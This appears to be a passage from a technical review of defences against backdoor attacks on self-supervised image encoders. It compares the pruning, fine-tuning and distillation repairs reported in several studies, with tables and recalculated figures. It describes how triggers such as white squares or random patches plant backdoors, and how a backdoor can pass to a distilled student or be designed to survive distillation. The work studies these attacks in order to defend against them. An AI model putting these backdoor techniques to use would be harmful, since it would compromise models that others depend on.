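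*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* tested the idea by pruning up to 500 channels from the next-to-last layer of backdoored CIFAR-10 models. In backdoored classifiers trained with labels, removing about 240 neurons brought ASR to zero with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In contrastive encoders, ASR and accuracy fell at a similar pace, and ASR became low only after the researchers had pruned almost every neuron. We would expect this if the trigger and the target class share neurons.

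Adversarial neuron pruning removes neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights, rather than inactive ones. In the original version, Wu and Wang's *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021), the defender searches for the changes to each neuron's weights, within a budget of 0.4, that raise the loss most. The defender then learns a mask for each neuron that keeps the loss low both with and without these changes, and removes the neurons whose masks shrink. Wu and Wang used CIFAR-10 classifiers and held back 10% of the training data (5,000 images) for the defence.

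Han, Song and colleagues replaced the classification loss with the contrastive loss and pruned the neurons that collapsed under perturbation. This probably makes the method less precise. With labels, a perturbation that activates the backdoor moves clean images to the wrong class, which sharply increases the loss. The contrastive loss would also rise if the perturbation made the encoder's representations of different images more similar. But it would rise too if the perturbation affected a neuron that the encoder uses to tell images apart, so the method may delete useful neurons along with harmful ones.

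The next table gives accuracy and then ASR, in percent, for each repair. The figures from Han, Sun and colleagues are averages over six combinations of encoder and task, and the others are averages over the three tasks with CIFAR-10 encoders. Two averages printed by Han, Song and colleagues do not match their task results, so the table uses recalculated values for ASR before repair (99.17, printed as 99.73) and after fine-pruning (24.51, printed as 29.51).

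| Study and attack | No repair | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Adversarial neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han, Sun and colleagues, BadEncoder | 76.30 / 97.67 | 68.17 / 17.54 | 69.64 / 20.99 | 69.29 / 32.49 |
| Han, Song and colleagues, BadEncoder | 75.92 / 99.17 | 68.03 / 21.60 | 64.09 / 24.51 | 60.70 / 29.42 |
| Zhang and colleagues, BadEncoder | 76.93 / 99.21 | 51.94 / 8.31 | 49.33 / 7.28 | not tested |
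| Han, Sun and colleagues, SSL-Backdoor | 72.92 / 50.68 | 70.37 / 16.94 | 70.44 / 20.48 | 70.70 / 13.74 |
| Han, Song and colleagues, SSL-Backdoor | 72.83 / 62.01 | 69.81 / 13.91 | 68.81 / 17.53 | 62.25 / 10.80 |

Fine-pruning does about as well as fine-tuning, or slightly worse. Its average attack success rate (ASR) is higher in Han, Sun and colleagues' BadEncoder experiments only because of one result, 63.36% on SVHN with a CIFAR-10 encoder. Over the other five combinations it averages 12.5%, against 14.3% for fine-tuning. But a clean encoder gives a far lower ASR on SVHN, so in that case much of the backdoor remained after pruning.

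Adversarial neuron pruning is the least reliable of the three against BadEncoder. With a CIFAR-10 encoder and STL-10 as the task, Han, Sun and colleagues measured an ASR of 75.93% and an accuracy of 57.98% after pruning, so the repair lowered accuracy by 18 points and left most of the backdoor in place. Han, Song and colleagues got almost the same accuracy on that task, 57.43%, but an ASR of 38.55%. On GTSRB the ASR was closer, at 26.78% and 12.72%, but accuracy was 76.94% in one study and 55.44% in the other. Han, Sun and colleagues call such neuron-based methods unstable and dependent on their parameters, and these differences support this.

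Adversarial neuron pruning has the lowest average ASR against SSL-Backdoor in both studies, but only because of its results on SVHN. Without that task, plain fine-tuning has higher average accuracy and lower average ASR in both studies. In Han, Sun and colleagues' results, fine-tuning averages 76.9% accuracy and 11.3% ASR, compared with 73.6% and 12.9% for adversarial neuron pruning. In Han, Song and colleagues' results, it averages 74.2% and 9.2%, compared with 60.3% and 11.3%.

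## Distilling into a fresh student

Distillation trains a new encoder, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the compromised one. The new encoder, called the fresh student, starts with random weights and is trained to imitate the backdoored encoder, the teacher, using only clean images, which don't contain the trigger. The repairer hopes that the student will learn the teacher's useful behaviour without the backdoor.

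### Imitating a network that has no classes

Distillation began with classifiers, where the student learns to reproduce the probability that the teacher gives to each class. An encoder outputs no such probabilities, so the student has to imitate the embeddings. The simplest way is to pass each clean image through both networks and penalise the difference. If f is the teacher, g the student and x₁ to xₙ the clean images, the loss is

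$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-\cos(f(x_i),g(x_i))\bigr)$$

Training updates only the student's weights. The teacher provides a target embedding for each image, so the distillation loss, unlike SimCLR's contrastive loss, doesn't need other images to keep the embeddings apart.

The student can also learn the similarities between images. Koohpayegani, Tejankar and Pirsiavash (2020), in *CompRess*, developed a method of this kind for compressing large self-supervised encoders into ones small enough to run on a user's own device. It compares each image with a large set of other images, the anchors. Let t be the teacher's embedding of the image and a₁ to aₘ its embeddings of the anchors, all scaled to length 1. The method turns the similarities into probabilities:

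$$p_j(t)=\frac{\exp(t^{\mathsf T}a_j/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}\exp(t^{\mathsf T}a_k/\tau)}$$

The student's embedding s gives a second set of probabilities, p(s). Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets, a measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The temperature τ controls how much more weight closer anchors get. Koohpayegani and colleagues mostly used 0.04, which gives an anchor with similarity 0.8 a probability 148 times that of one with similarity 0.6. At a temperature of 1, the ratio would be only 1.2. The student therefore learns mainly to match the teacher on each image's near neighbours. A batch of 256 images may not contain any close neighbour of a given image, so the method keeps a queue of 128,000 embeddings from recent batches to use as anchors.

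The student can have its own queue of anchor embeddings, in which case it only has to reproduce the pattern of similarities. Or it can use the teacher's anchors, which can make early training faster and more stable because those anchors are already good. With the teacher's anchors, the gradient (ignoring the scaling to length 1) is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(p_j(s)-p_j(t)\bigr)\,a_j$$

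Training moves s towards anchors to which the student gives too little probability and away from those to which it gives too much. The divergence is zero only if s and t have the same similarity to every anchor, up to a shared constant. With thousands of varied anchors, that forces s to equal t. This loss therefore has the same optimum as matching the embeddings directly, and the two differ only in which mistakes they penalise most.

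That difference affects accuracy a lot. Koohpayegani and colleagues distilled a ResNet-50 into the smaller ResNet-18 on all of ImageNet, then trained a linear classifier on the student's features. Direct matching gave 52.2% accuracy. Rescaling both networks' embeddings to common statistics raised this to 58.2%, and the similarity loss with the teacher's anchors reached 62.6%, compared with 70.8% for the teacher.

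### The first use as a defence

Saha and colleagues introduced SSL-Backdoor and proposed distillation as a defence in the same paper. Yoshida and Fujino had already shown that distilling a backdoored classifier on clean data can remove the backdoor. Saha and colleagues expected this to work for encoders too, because a student that never sees the trigger has no chance to associate it with the target class. They used CompRess, which three of the paper's four authors had developed, with the teacher's anchors.

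They tested MoCo v2 encoders trained on ImageNet-100 with the patch on every image of the target class, which makes up 1% of the dataset. They reasoned that a defence that works against this attack should also work against weaker ones. They distilled the encoders on 25%, 10% or 5% of the dataset (roughly 32,500, 13,000 or 6,500 images). The table gives the results, with a clean encoder for comparison. False positives are out of a possible 4,950.

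| Encoder | Accuracy, ordinary images (%) | Accuracy, patched images (%) | False positives, ordinary | False positives, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 49.9 | 47.0 | 23.0 | 22.8 |
| Backdoored | 50.1 | 31.8 | 26.2 | 1,683.2 |
| Distilled, 25% clean data | 44.6 | 42.0 | 34.5 | 37.9 |
| Distilled, 10% clean data | 38.3 | 35.7 | 40.5 | 44.8 |
| Distilled, 5% clean data | 32.1 | 29.4 | 41.0 | 53.7 |

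As the clean set shrinks, false positives on patched images rise from 38 to 54, partly because the classifier also makes more mistakes on ordinary images. With 5% clean data, the classifier wrongly puts 41 ordinary images and 54 patched ones in the target class, so the patch accounts for about 13 errors, compared with about 3 with 25% clean data and 1,657 in the backdoored encoder. The defence weakens a little with less clean data, but it still removes nearly all of this backdoor with the smallest clean set.

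The main problem is the loss of accuracy. Saha and colleagues assumed that distilling on a small clean set would not reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell by 5.5 points with 25% clean data and by 18 points with 5%, and they list this sensitivity among the defence's limitations. Koohpayegani and colleagues trained their students on all of ImageNet, about 1.3 million images, while the defence had at most a fortieth of that. The small clean sets also provide few distinct anchors. If Saha and colleagues kept the default queue, it would hold about 20 embeddings of each image with a clean set of 6,500 images.

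### What followed

Later work did not always credit the idea to its source. Han, Sun and colleagues cite Saha and colleagues for the attack, but they credit the 2024 study by Han, Song and colleagues with being the first to explore distillation as a repair for encoders. They cite that study under its earlier title, *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder*.

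*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders via Self-supervised Knowledge Distillation*, by Bie and colleagues, adapts neural attention distillation (NAD) from supervised classifiers, according to the SSLDefender paper by Zhang and colleagues. In NAD, the teacher is a copy of the backdoored network fine-tuned on clean data. The student is the backdoored network itself rather than a fresh one, so it has the backdoor when training starts. It learns to match the teacher's attention maps, which summarize where in the image each layer responds.

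Zhang and colleagues call Bie and colleagues' method highly effective against BadEncoder in non-targeted scenarios. "Non-targeted" usually means that any wrong label counts as a successful attack, unlike ASR for a chosen target class. They criticise Bie and colleagues for concentrating on attacks from supervised learning and neglecting those designed for self-supervised encoders. Because Bie and colleagues released no code, Zhang and colleagues had to rebuild the method from NAD.

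Han, Sun and colleagues also adapted NAD to encoders, with less impressive results. Against BadEncoder, NAD left an average ASR of 18.69%, about one point higher than plain fine-tuning, and an accuracy of 71.48%, about three points higher. Their version may differ from Bie and colleagues' in ways that affect the results, but these figures give little reason to expect NAD to remove more of the backdoor than fine-tuning does.

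### A backdoor that passes through clean images

An experiment by Han, Sun and colleagues suggests that a fresh student can inherit its teacher's backdoor. Their method, MIMIC, trains the student on 2,000 clean images with a loss that has several parts, and they removed parts to see what each contributed. In one run, they kept only the loss for matching the teacher's embeddings and a contrastive loss on the clean images. With a CIFAR-10 encoder as the teacher and GTSRB traffic-sign classification as the task, the student's ASR was 69.04%.

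They don't say which attack was used on the teacher. The backdoored encoder's ASR on this task was 99.09% after BadEncoder and 67.72% after SSL-Backdoor. Measured from the 2.79% ASR that Jia and colleagues found for a clean encoder, the student inherited a little over two thirds of the backdoor's effect if the attack was BadEncoder, and all of it if the attack was SSL-Backdoor. The complete MIMIC method reduced ASR to 1.36% for BadEncoder and 3.19% for SSL-Backdoor, so random starting weights were not enough on their own to remove the backdoor.

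Han, Sun and colleagues explain the inheritance by saying that the loss copies the encoder's complete features, including some of the backdoor. But they also argue that the neurons behind the backdoor stay dormant on clean images, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In this experiment, the teacher affects the student only through its embeddings of clean images. If those embeddings were exactly the ones a clean encoder would give, distilling either encoder would be the same computation and produce the same student. So if the student did inherit the backdoor, the teacher's embeddings of clean images must have contained some trace of it.

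Such traces are plausible. BadEncoder raised accuracy on SVHN by about ten points, so the attack changes how the encoder treats some ordinary images. For data-poisoning attacks, *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* found that clean images of the target class lie among the triggered ones in feature space.

The student still has to learn to associate the trigger with the target class, and it is less clear how clean images could help with this. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, and none of its classes is a traffic sign. The student may learn the association from clean images that happen to look a little like triggered ones. Han, Sun and colleagues used a plain white square as the trigger. Many ordinary photographs have a pale patch of sky or snow, and a teacher that reacts strongly to a white square may react weakly to those. By copying many of these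 weak reactions, the student might learn to react strongly to the trigger itself.

This would also explain why Saha and colleagues found that the student inherited almost none of the backdoor. Their triggers were patches of random colours, which rarely occur in photographs. But their experiment also had at least three times as many clean images, a different loss, and a weaker backdoor, which sent only about a third of patched images to the target class. Nobody seems to have tested these factors separately. A researcher who knows the trigger could easily test this explanation by removing the clean images that most resemble the trigger and checking whether the student's ASR falls.

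The loss probably matters as well. Han, Sun and colleagues also tested MEDIC, a supervised method that clones a network into an empty one and prioritizes its more important neurons. On the same task and with the same number of clean images, its ASR was 5.77% after BadEncoder and 6.63% after SSL-Backdoor, but accuracy fell from 83.37% to 73.15% in the BadEncoder case. In MIMIC, increasing the weight of the contrastive loss, which doesn't involve the teacher, lowered ASR. Both results fit the idea that the backdoor transfers through the embedding-matching part of the loss.

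The 69.04% could also be explained by a weak student. An encoder trained on 2,000 images may be so weak that a white square dominates its embedding of any picture. Triggered images would then have similar embeddings whether or not the teacher had a backdoor, and the classifier would give most of them the same label. With 43 kinds of sign, though, that label is unlikely to be the attacker's target by chance. Distilling a clean encoder with the same loss and measuring the student's ASR could rule this explanation out. Han, Sun and colleagues applied the full MIMIC method to clean encoders, but they reported only accuracy.

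The 69.04% result is the main evidence that a fresh student can inherit a backdoor, and it comes from one encoder and one task. Zhang and colleagues' student kept an ASR of 65.27% after learning only to match a teacher on clean images, but it started from the backdoored weights, so the backdoor may have survived in them.

*BASK* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a backdoor for self-supervised encoders that is meant to survive distillation. BadEncoder and SSL-Backdoor are not designed to influence what a student learns, so a repair that works against them may fail against an attacker who expects distillation.

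## Which teacher, which starting weights, which loss

Anyone who repairs a compromised encoder by distillation has to choose a teacher, the student's starting weights and a loss. Han, Song and colleagues compared options for all three. They pre-trained ResNet-18 encoders on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, attacked them with BadEncoder or SSL-Backdoor, and built classifiers for STL-10, SVHN and GTSRB. The clean set was again 2,500 images.

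They made four teachers by repairing the backdoored encoder with fine-tuning, fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning, and a version of MOTH that searches for a trigger and trains the encoder to ignore it. They then distilled each teacher into three students: a copy of the backdoored encoder, a fresh student with random weights, and a warm-up student that also began with random weights but was first trained on the clean images with the contrastive loss. With two attacks and three tasks, this gave 72 results. Finally, they compared six losses using the teacher and student they judged best.

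In most experiments, distillation ran for 500 epochs. Not counting the warm-up or teacher preparation, that is 1.25 million image presentations, about a twelfth of the 15 million in the encoders' original pre-training.

### Neural attention distillation

Han, Song and colleagues started from neural attention distillation (NAD), in which a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network teaches the backdoored network. Li, Lyu and colleagues designed NAD for classifiers trained with labels (*Neural Attention Distillation*, 2021).

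The student learns by matching the teacher's attention maps. Each layer of an image network outputs C channels, and each channel is a grid of numbers that records how strongly a feature responds at each position. If F_i is the grid for channel i, the map that worked best in their experiments is

$$\mathcal{A}(F)=\sum_{i=1}^{C}|F_i|^2$$

Summing the squared activations across channels at each position reduces the whole layer to one grid. Squaring gives more weight to positions where a few channels respond strongly. A position with one channel at 4 and a position with four channels at 1 have the same plain sum, but their sums of squares are 16 and 4. A trigger that strongly activates a few channels will therefore stand out.

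For a given layer, with F_T for the teacher and F_S for the student, the loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{att}}=\left\|\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_T)\|_2}-\frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S)}{\|\mathcal{A}(F_S)\|_2}\right\|_2$$

Dividing each map by its length removes differences in overall strength. Two vectors of length 1 with an angle θ between them are √(2 − 2 cos θ) apart, so the loss depends only on how differently the two networks distribute their activity across the image. Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) had used this kind of loss in *Paying More Attention to Attention* to improve ordinary students by making them imitate a stronger network.

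Li, Lyu and colleagues add up this loss over the network's groups of layers, multiply the sum by a weight β, and add the usual classification loss. They tested NAD on a small network against six attacks, using 5% of the training data as the clean set. The average ASR fell from 99.04% to 7.22%, and accuracy from 83.50% to 80.83%. Fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 37.36% at almost the same accuracy (80.61%).

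This result depended on matching attention maps. Against BadNets, a simple patch attack, the ASR was 3.81% with attention maps and 98.44% with raw activations. The paper argues that attention maps work better because summing over channels collects a trigger's effect when it is scattered across many of them, and because backdoor neurons receive a gradient through the map even when clean images do not activate them.

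The second reason can't be right for a completely inactive neuron, because the derivative of the map with respect to F_i is 2F_i, which is zero when F_i is zero. A weakly active neuron receives a weak gradient. NAD therefore probably depends on clean images activating the backdoor neurons at least slightly.

Li, Lyu and colleagues set β separately for each attack, and they recommend raising it until accuracy drops below an acceptable level. They also stop training when validation accuracy stops improving, because a student trained for too long starts to copy what remains of the teacher's backdoor. Both rules require labels to measure accuracy, so someone repairing an encoder with only unlabelled images can't follow them.

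Their comparison of maps that sum over the channels with maps that average over them also gives an idea of how much results vary by chance. Averaging divides the map by the number of channels, but this factor cancels when the loss divides the map by its length, so both versions give the same loss. Yet after five epochs the ASR was 6.89% with summed absolute values and 12.28% with averaged ones. Unless their code differs from the formula, a gap of five points can arise by chance.

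A newer method of the same kind already existed when Han, Song and colleagues tested NAD, although they describe NAD as the newest. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, argue that NAD leaves too high an ASR because it compares only attention maps of the same order, meaning the same power of the activations. Their method also matches the relations between maps of different orders. They report an ASR up to 94.85% lower than NAD's, but this is the best case and not necessarily typical. Han, Song and colleagues discuss this method in the first version of their study, *On the Effectiveness of Distillation in Mitigating Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoder*, but did not test it on encoders.

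### The headline figure

Han, Song and colleagues report in their abstract that distillation cuts ASR from 80.87% to 27.51% and lowers accuracy by 6.35 points. The two ASRs are not comparable, because the first is an average over both attacks, including the misprinted BadEncoder average of 99.73%, and the second is for BadEncoder alone.

Against BadEncoder alone, ASR fell from 99.17% to 27.51%, and the accuracy loss of 6.35 points is correct. Averaged over both attacks, ASR fell from 80.59% to 18.4% and accuracy by 4.2 points, so the abstract makes the repair look worse than it was overall.

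The headline also describes plain NAD, with a fine-tuned teacher and the backdoored encoder as the student, which isn't the set-up that Han, Song and colleagues recommend. In the body of the paper they give this experiment's ASR as 15.27%, but that is the warm-up student's ASR. In the first version they also state that the fine-tuned teacher reduces ASR from 62.01% to 17.76%, but the first figure is for SSL-Backdoor alone and the second is for both attacks. Their task-by-task results are more reliable than their summaries.

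### The teacher and the starting weights

The effect of these choices is clearest on STL-10 after the BadEncoder attack, where all four teachers still have a clear backdoor. With a clean encoder, Jia and colleagues measured an ASR of only 10.38% on STL-10. The table gives the ASR of each teacher and of its three students.

| How the teacher was repaired | Teacher's ASR (%) | Backdoored student (%) | Fresh student (%) | Warm-up student (%) |
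|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 22.51 | 24.37 | 11.88 | 12.23 |
| Fine-pruning | 24.59 | 20.88 | 12.88 | 1.81 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 38.55 | 31.72 | 17.36 | 13.61 |
| MOTH | 36.00 | 21.10 | 11.40 | 10.83 |

The starting weights matter more than the teacher. Students that start from the backdoored weights end up with an ASR between 21% and 32%, while those that start from random weights, with or without a warm-up, mostly end up close to the clean encoder, even when their teacher's ASR is above 35%.

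The figure of 1.81% is probably an error. A tenth of the test images are trucks, the target class, so an ASR this low would mean the classifier mislabels at least 82% of triggered trucks. The figure makes the fine-pruned teacher look slightly better than the fine-tuned one against BadEncoder, with an average ASR of 15.01% compared with 15.27%. If the true figure were about 12%, the fine-pruned teacher's average would be about 18%.

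On SVHN after SSL-Backdoor, MOTH barely removed the backdoor from the teacher, which still had an ASR of 73.15%. Among the students distilled from it, the backdoored student had an ASR of 69.19%, the fresh student 12.13% and the warm-up student 5.17%. Distillation from a badly compromised teacher can therefore give a nearly clean encoder, at least with this loss.

These results count against one explanation of why NAD works poorly on encoders. Han, Sun and colleagues tried NAD and blamed the fine-tuned teacher, which forgets useful features and inherits some of the backdoor. But fresh students of the same teachers largely avoid the backdoor, so what remains in a NAD student seems to come mostly from its own starting weights. Han, Sun and colleagues also recommend a student with random weights. They judge that the earlier study by Han, Song and colleagues failed to find a way to remove backdoors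 securely while keeping the encoder's performance.

The choice of teacher mainly affects accuracy. With warm-up students, and leaving out SVHN because of its odd accuracy gains, average accuracy over the two attacks was 71.8% with the fine-tuned teacher, 71.0% with the fine-pruned one, 65.3% with adversarial neuron pruning and 61.5% with MOTH. Han, Song and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes the best teacher, and these figures support them. They suggest that the other three methods rest on ideas verified only on classifiers trained with labels.

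### What distillation adds to fine-tuning

The fine-tuned teacher is itself a repaired encoder, so distillation is worthwhile only if the student outperforms it. The table compares them, with results averaged over both attacks. Every student was distilled from the fine-tuned teacher using the attention-map loss.

| Encoder | Accuracy, three tasks (%) | ASR, three tasks (%) | Accuracy without SVHN (%) | ASR without SVHN (%) |
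|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, no repair | 74.4 | 80.6 | 77.6 | 75.6 |
| Fine-tuned only | 68.9 | 17.8 | 73.9 | 11.5 |
| Distilled, backdoored student | 70.1 | 18.4 | 74.3 | 12.0 |
| Distilled, fresh student | 69.9 | 11.7 | 69.1 | 8.0 |
| Distilled, warm-up student | 69.5 | 12.1 | 71.8 | 7.7 |

NAD in its original form, with the backdoored encoder as the student, gains about a point of accuracy over fine-tuning but does not lower ASR, whereas on classifiers it lowered ASR by 30 points more than fine-tuning did. One reason is that fine-tuning works better on these encoders, so less of the backdoor is left to remove. Another may be the lack of labels for tuning.

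Han, Song and colleagues recommend the warm-up student. Its ASR is 12.1%, 5.7 points lower than with fine-tuning alone, and it loses 4.9 points of accuracy, compared with 5.5 for fine-tuning. SVHN accounts for more than half of the reduction in ASR and all of the gain in accuracy. Without SVHN, the warm-up student's ASR is 3.8 points lower than the fine-tuned encoder's, but its accuracy is also 2.0 points lower.

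Most of that 3.8-point gain comes from STL-10 after BadEncoder. There, distillation cut ASR from 22.51% to 12.23%, near the clean encoder's level, while accuracy fell from 68.86% to 67.16%. On GTSRB after the same attack, fine-tuning had already reduced ASR to 5.23%, slightly below the target class's share of the test images. Distillation left it at 5.06% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. A second stage of repair is worthwhile where fine-tuning leaves a real backdoor, but a repairer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell whether one remains.

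### Do warm-up students help?

Han, Song and colleagues prefer warm-up students because a network with random weights has no backdoor but also no useful features. In their averages over all four teachers, warm-up students lose 5.82 points of accuracy compared with the backdoored encoder. They report a loss of 6.05 points for fresh students, but the figure calculated from their tables is 11.05, so 6.05 is probably a misprint. Average ASR is almost the same, at 13.2% for warm-up students and 12.8% for fresh ones.

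This gap of 5.2 points comes entirely from GTSRB, the traffic-sign task. There, warm-up students were more accurate than fresh ones with every teacher and after both attacks, by 19 points on average. With the MOTH teacher after BadEncoder, the fresh student reached 19.46% and the warm-up student 55.62%. On the other two tasks, fresh students were slightly better on average, by 0.4 points on STL-10 and 2.6 on SVHN.

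The advantage of warm-up students also depends on the teacher. With the fine-tuned teacher, which Han, Song and colleagues recommend, fresh students average 69.86% accuracy and 11.69% ASR, and warm-up students average 69.51% and 12.07%. Without SVHN, warm-up students are 2.7 points more accurate at about the same ASR, again because of GTSRB. To illustrate the weakness of fresh students, Han, Song and colleagues cite the most favourable of the six comparisons for the warm-up, GTSRB after SSL-Backdoor, where the fresh student loses 10.75 points and the other two lose less than 2.

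Some entries in their tables may also be wrong, because three pairs of set-ups have identical accuracy and ASR, and separate training runs would hardly ever agree on both numbers to the second decimal. For GTSRB after BadEncoder, the fresh student with the fine-tuned teacher and the warm-up student with the fine-pruned teacher both have an accuracy of 70.64% and an ASR of 5.63%. On the same task, the recommended set-up and the backdoored student with the fine-pruned teacher both have 75.36% and 5.06%. The third pair is on SVHN. The advantage on GTSRB doesn't depend on these entries, since the gap is larger after SSL-Backdoor (77.49% against 68.21%).

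The warm-up probably helps most when distillation transfers little. CIFAR-10 contains no traffic signs, and attention maps show where a network responds but little about which features it responds to. Contrastive training on the same images at least teaches the student to tell pictures apart by shape and colour. This is a guess, and the simplest test would be the warm-up student's score before distillation, which is missing.

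On STL-10, the teachers' accuracy ranged from 57.4% to 69.2%, while the fresh students' ranged from 64.7% to 69.1%. The teacher that was backdoored with BadEncoder and then repaired with adversarial neuron pruning reached 57.43%, and its fresh student reached 66.83%. A student that only copied its teacher would be unlikely to beat it by nine points, so the clean images may have contributed much of this accuracy.

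For classifiers, Li, Lyu and colleagues compared repairing a backdoored network with training a new one on clean images alone. The new network, trained with labels on 5% of CIFAR-10, reached 61.21% accuracy, while NAD with a fine-tuned teacher kept 81.17%, so the compromised classifier was clearly worth repairing. Using the new network as the teacher and the backdoored network as the student removed the backdoor about as well, but accuracy was only 74.53%.

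### Six losses

Han, Song and colleagues compared the losses using only the fine-tuned teacher and the warm-up student. Two of the losses compare the networks' output features, two compare attention, and two compare several layers. The categories overlap because ATD, the attention-map loss from NAD, also applies to every layer. The table gives averages over both attacks and all three tasks, except in the last column, which gives the ASR on STL-10 after BadEncoder.

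| Loss | What the student matches | Accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | ASR on STL-10, BadEncoder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FitNets | Output features | 69.5 | 13.9 | 18.88 |
| CC | Output features and how images relate to each other | 64.8 | 15.8 | 18.28 |
| ATD | Attention maps | 69.5 | 12.1 | 12.23 |
| AFD | Attention, mainly of the most important neurons | 49.2 | 11.2 | 7.06 |
| SP | Similarities between images, at several layers | 62.8 | 14.3 | 10.57 |
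| KD | Outputs of several layers | 64.4 | 17.3 | 11.32 |

ATD has the best combination of accuracy and ASR, but it and FitNets are equally accurate, and the 1.9-point gap in ASR could be due to chance. Without SVHN, FitNets has higher average accuracy than ATD (73.9% vs. 71.8%) but also higher average ASR (11.0% vs. 7.7%).

The FitNets student is close to a copy of its teacher, which has 73.9% accuracy and 11.5% ASR on the same tasks. Matching the output features reproduces the teacher's embeddings, including what is left of the backdoor. On STL-10 after BadEncoder, both losses that match output features left an ASR of more than 18%, while the other four left between 7% and 12%. This supports the idea that a backdoor passes to the student through its teacher's embeddings, but the pattern does not appear after SSL-Backdoor, where FitNets and CC left ASRs of 11.41% and 9.12% on STL-10.

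Attention maps may transmit less of a backdoor because they discard the information that BadEncoder relies on. The attack sends triggered images in a particular direction in the embedding space. An attention map sums over all the channels, so two encoders can have identical maps and still represent an image with different channels. A student that matches only the maps therefore learns little about that direction. Han, Song and colleagues may not have used the maps alone. In the first version of their paper, they say they consider both hidden layers and embeddings, but neither version gives the full loss.

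Han, Song and colleagues report that attention-based losses had the lowest ASR as a group, averaging 11.62%, compared with 14.88% for feature losses and 15.77% for layer losses. But AFD, one of the attention losses, lowers that average by damaging the encoder so badly that its accuracy is 25 points below the undefended encoder's. They suggest that AFD relies on a few very active neurons, which may include backdoored ones. ATD is the only attention loss that worked, so the comparison supports ATD more than attention losses in general.

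### Longer training, repetition and more clean images

The first version also includes tests of the training schedule and the size of the clean set. Han, Song and colleagues varied the length of distillation against BadEncoder from 100 to 1,000 epochs. Accuracy changed by less than 2.5 points on every task. ASR was fairly stable on GTSRB and STL-10, but on SVHN it ranged from 22.86% to 41.01%. Fine-tuning's 37.06% on SVHN falls within that range, so distillation's advantage on that task could depend on when training stops.

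They also repeated the procedure by fine-tuning the distilled student to make a new teacher and distilling again. On GTSRB after BadEncoder, this did not lower ASR and sometimes raised it by about five points. They conclude that one round is enough, but the ASR after the first round was already 5.06%, below the target class's 5.5% share of the images, so no measurable backdoor was left to remove. Repeating it on STL-10, with a backdoored student, would have been a better test.

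More clean images improved accuracy. On GTSRB, it rose from 66.2% with 1% of the pre-training data (500 images) to 74.33% with 6% (3,000 images). ASR showed no such trend and was lowest at 1% for STL-10, 4% for GTSRB and 5% for SVHN. Saha and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different loss. As the number of clean images fell, accuracy dropped long before the backdoor began to survive.

### Deeper encoders and other pre-training methods

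Han, Song and colleagues tested whether distillation also works on larger ResNets and on encoders trained with MoCo v2 and BYOL. The table gives accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR), both in percent.

| Encoder | Before repair | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SimCLR | 77.78 / 99.76 | 71.92 / 24.37 |
| ResNet-34, SimCLR | 77.41 / 99.86 | 70.36 / 10.05 |
| ResNet-50, SimCLR | 77.71 / 99.99 | 72.41 / 12.27 |
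| ResNet-18, MoCo v2 | 72.85 / 99.98 | 70.70 / 26.83 |
| ResNet-18, BYOL | 75.63 / 99.98 | 73.42 / 22.95 |

They do not name the task or the student, but the distilled ResNet-18's figures are identical to their STL-10 result for the backdoored student with the fine-tuned teacher. These tests therefore seem to use plain NAD on STL-10 rather than the warm-up student they recommend. The figures before repair differ from those in the main experiment, where the same encoder had 76.18% accuracy and 99.73% ASR, so the accuracy loss is uncertain by a point or two.

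On STL-10, the two deeper encoders came out almost clean, since trucks make up 10% of the images and about that share would be classified as trucks even without a backdoor. Han, Song and colleagues attribute the deeper encoders' result to their having more layers, and so more terms in the distillation loss. That would be true if the loss had a term for every layer, but in NAD each group of layers contributes one term, and ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 all have four groups. The cause is unclear, and with one result per network, the difference could partly be chance.

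The MoCo v2 and BYOL encoders kept more of the backdoor. Their ASRs were 26.83% and 22.95%, so even if the classifier labels every triggered truck correctly, it also labels at least 19% and 14% of the other triggered images "truck". Accuracy fell by only about 2.2 points in both cases. Han, Song and colleagues report losses of 2.95% and 2.92% because they express them as proportions of the original accuracy. Plain NAD gives a similar partial repair for all three pre-training methods, but these tests do not show whether a fresh or warm-up student would do better on MoCo v2 or BYOL, as it does on SimCLR.

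Other attacks are harder to remove. Distillation left an ASR of 36.27% on STL-10 when the BadEncoder trigger was a 15-by-15 square, and 40.95% against BLTO, a newer attack that optimises the trigger along with the encoder's features. All of these encoders are ResNets pre-trained on CIFAR-10. Han, Song and colleagues also tried to attack a vision transformer, the architecture of many recent large encoders, but BadEncoder reduced its accuracy to less than 30%, so they had no working backdoored transformer to repair.

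## Weighting layers by mutual information

MIMIC, by Han, Sun and colleagues, trains a fresh student to match the teacher's attention maps, as the most successful students in the previous experiments did. Unlike in those experiments, the teacher is the suspect encoder itself, without any fine-tuning, so it has not yet forgotten anything. MIMIC also weights each layer's attention maps according to an estimate of how closely that layer is tied to the encoder's final embedding. The researchers believe this estimate shows where the encoder keeps its useful knowledge, so the student can copy that knowledge and leave the backdoor behind. They released the method in 2024, and *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* published it in 2025.

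### From information estimates to layer weights

The estimate is of mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Z)=H(X)-H(X\mid Z)$$

H(X) is the entropy of X, the uncertainty about its value, and H(X|Z) is the uncertainty that remains once Z is known. If X is an image picked at random from a set of 2,000, identifying it takes about 11 yes-or-no questions, so H(X) is about 11 bits. The mutual information is then about 11 bits if Z identifies the image and zero if Z is unrelated to it.

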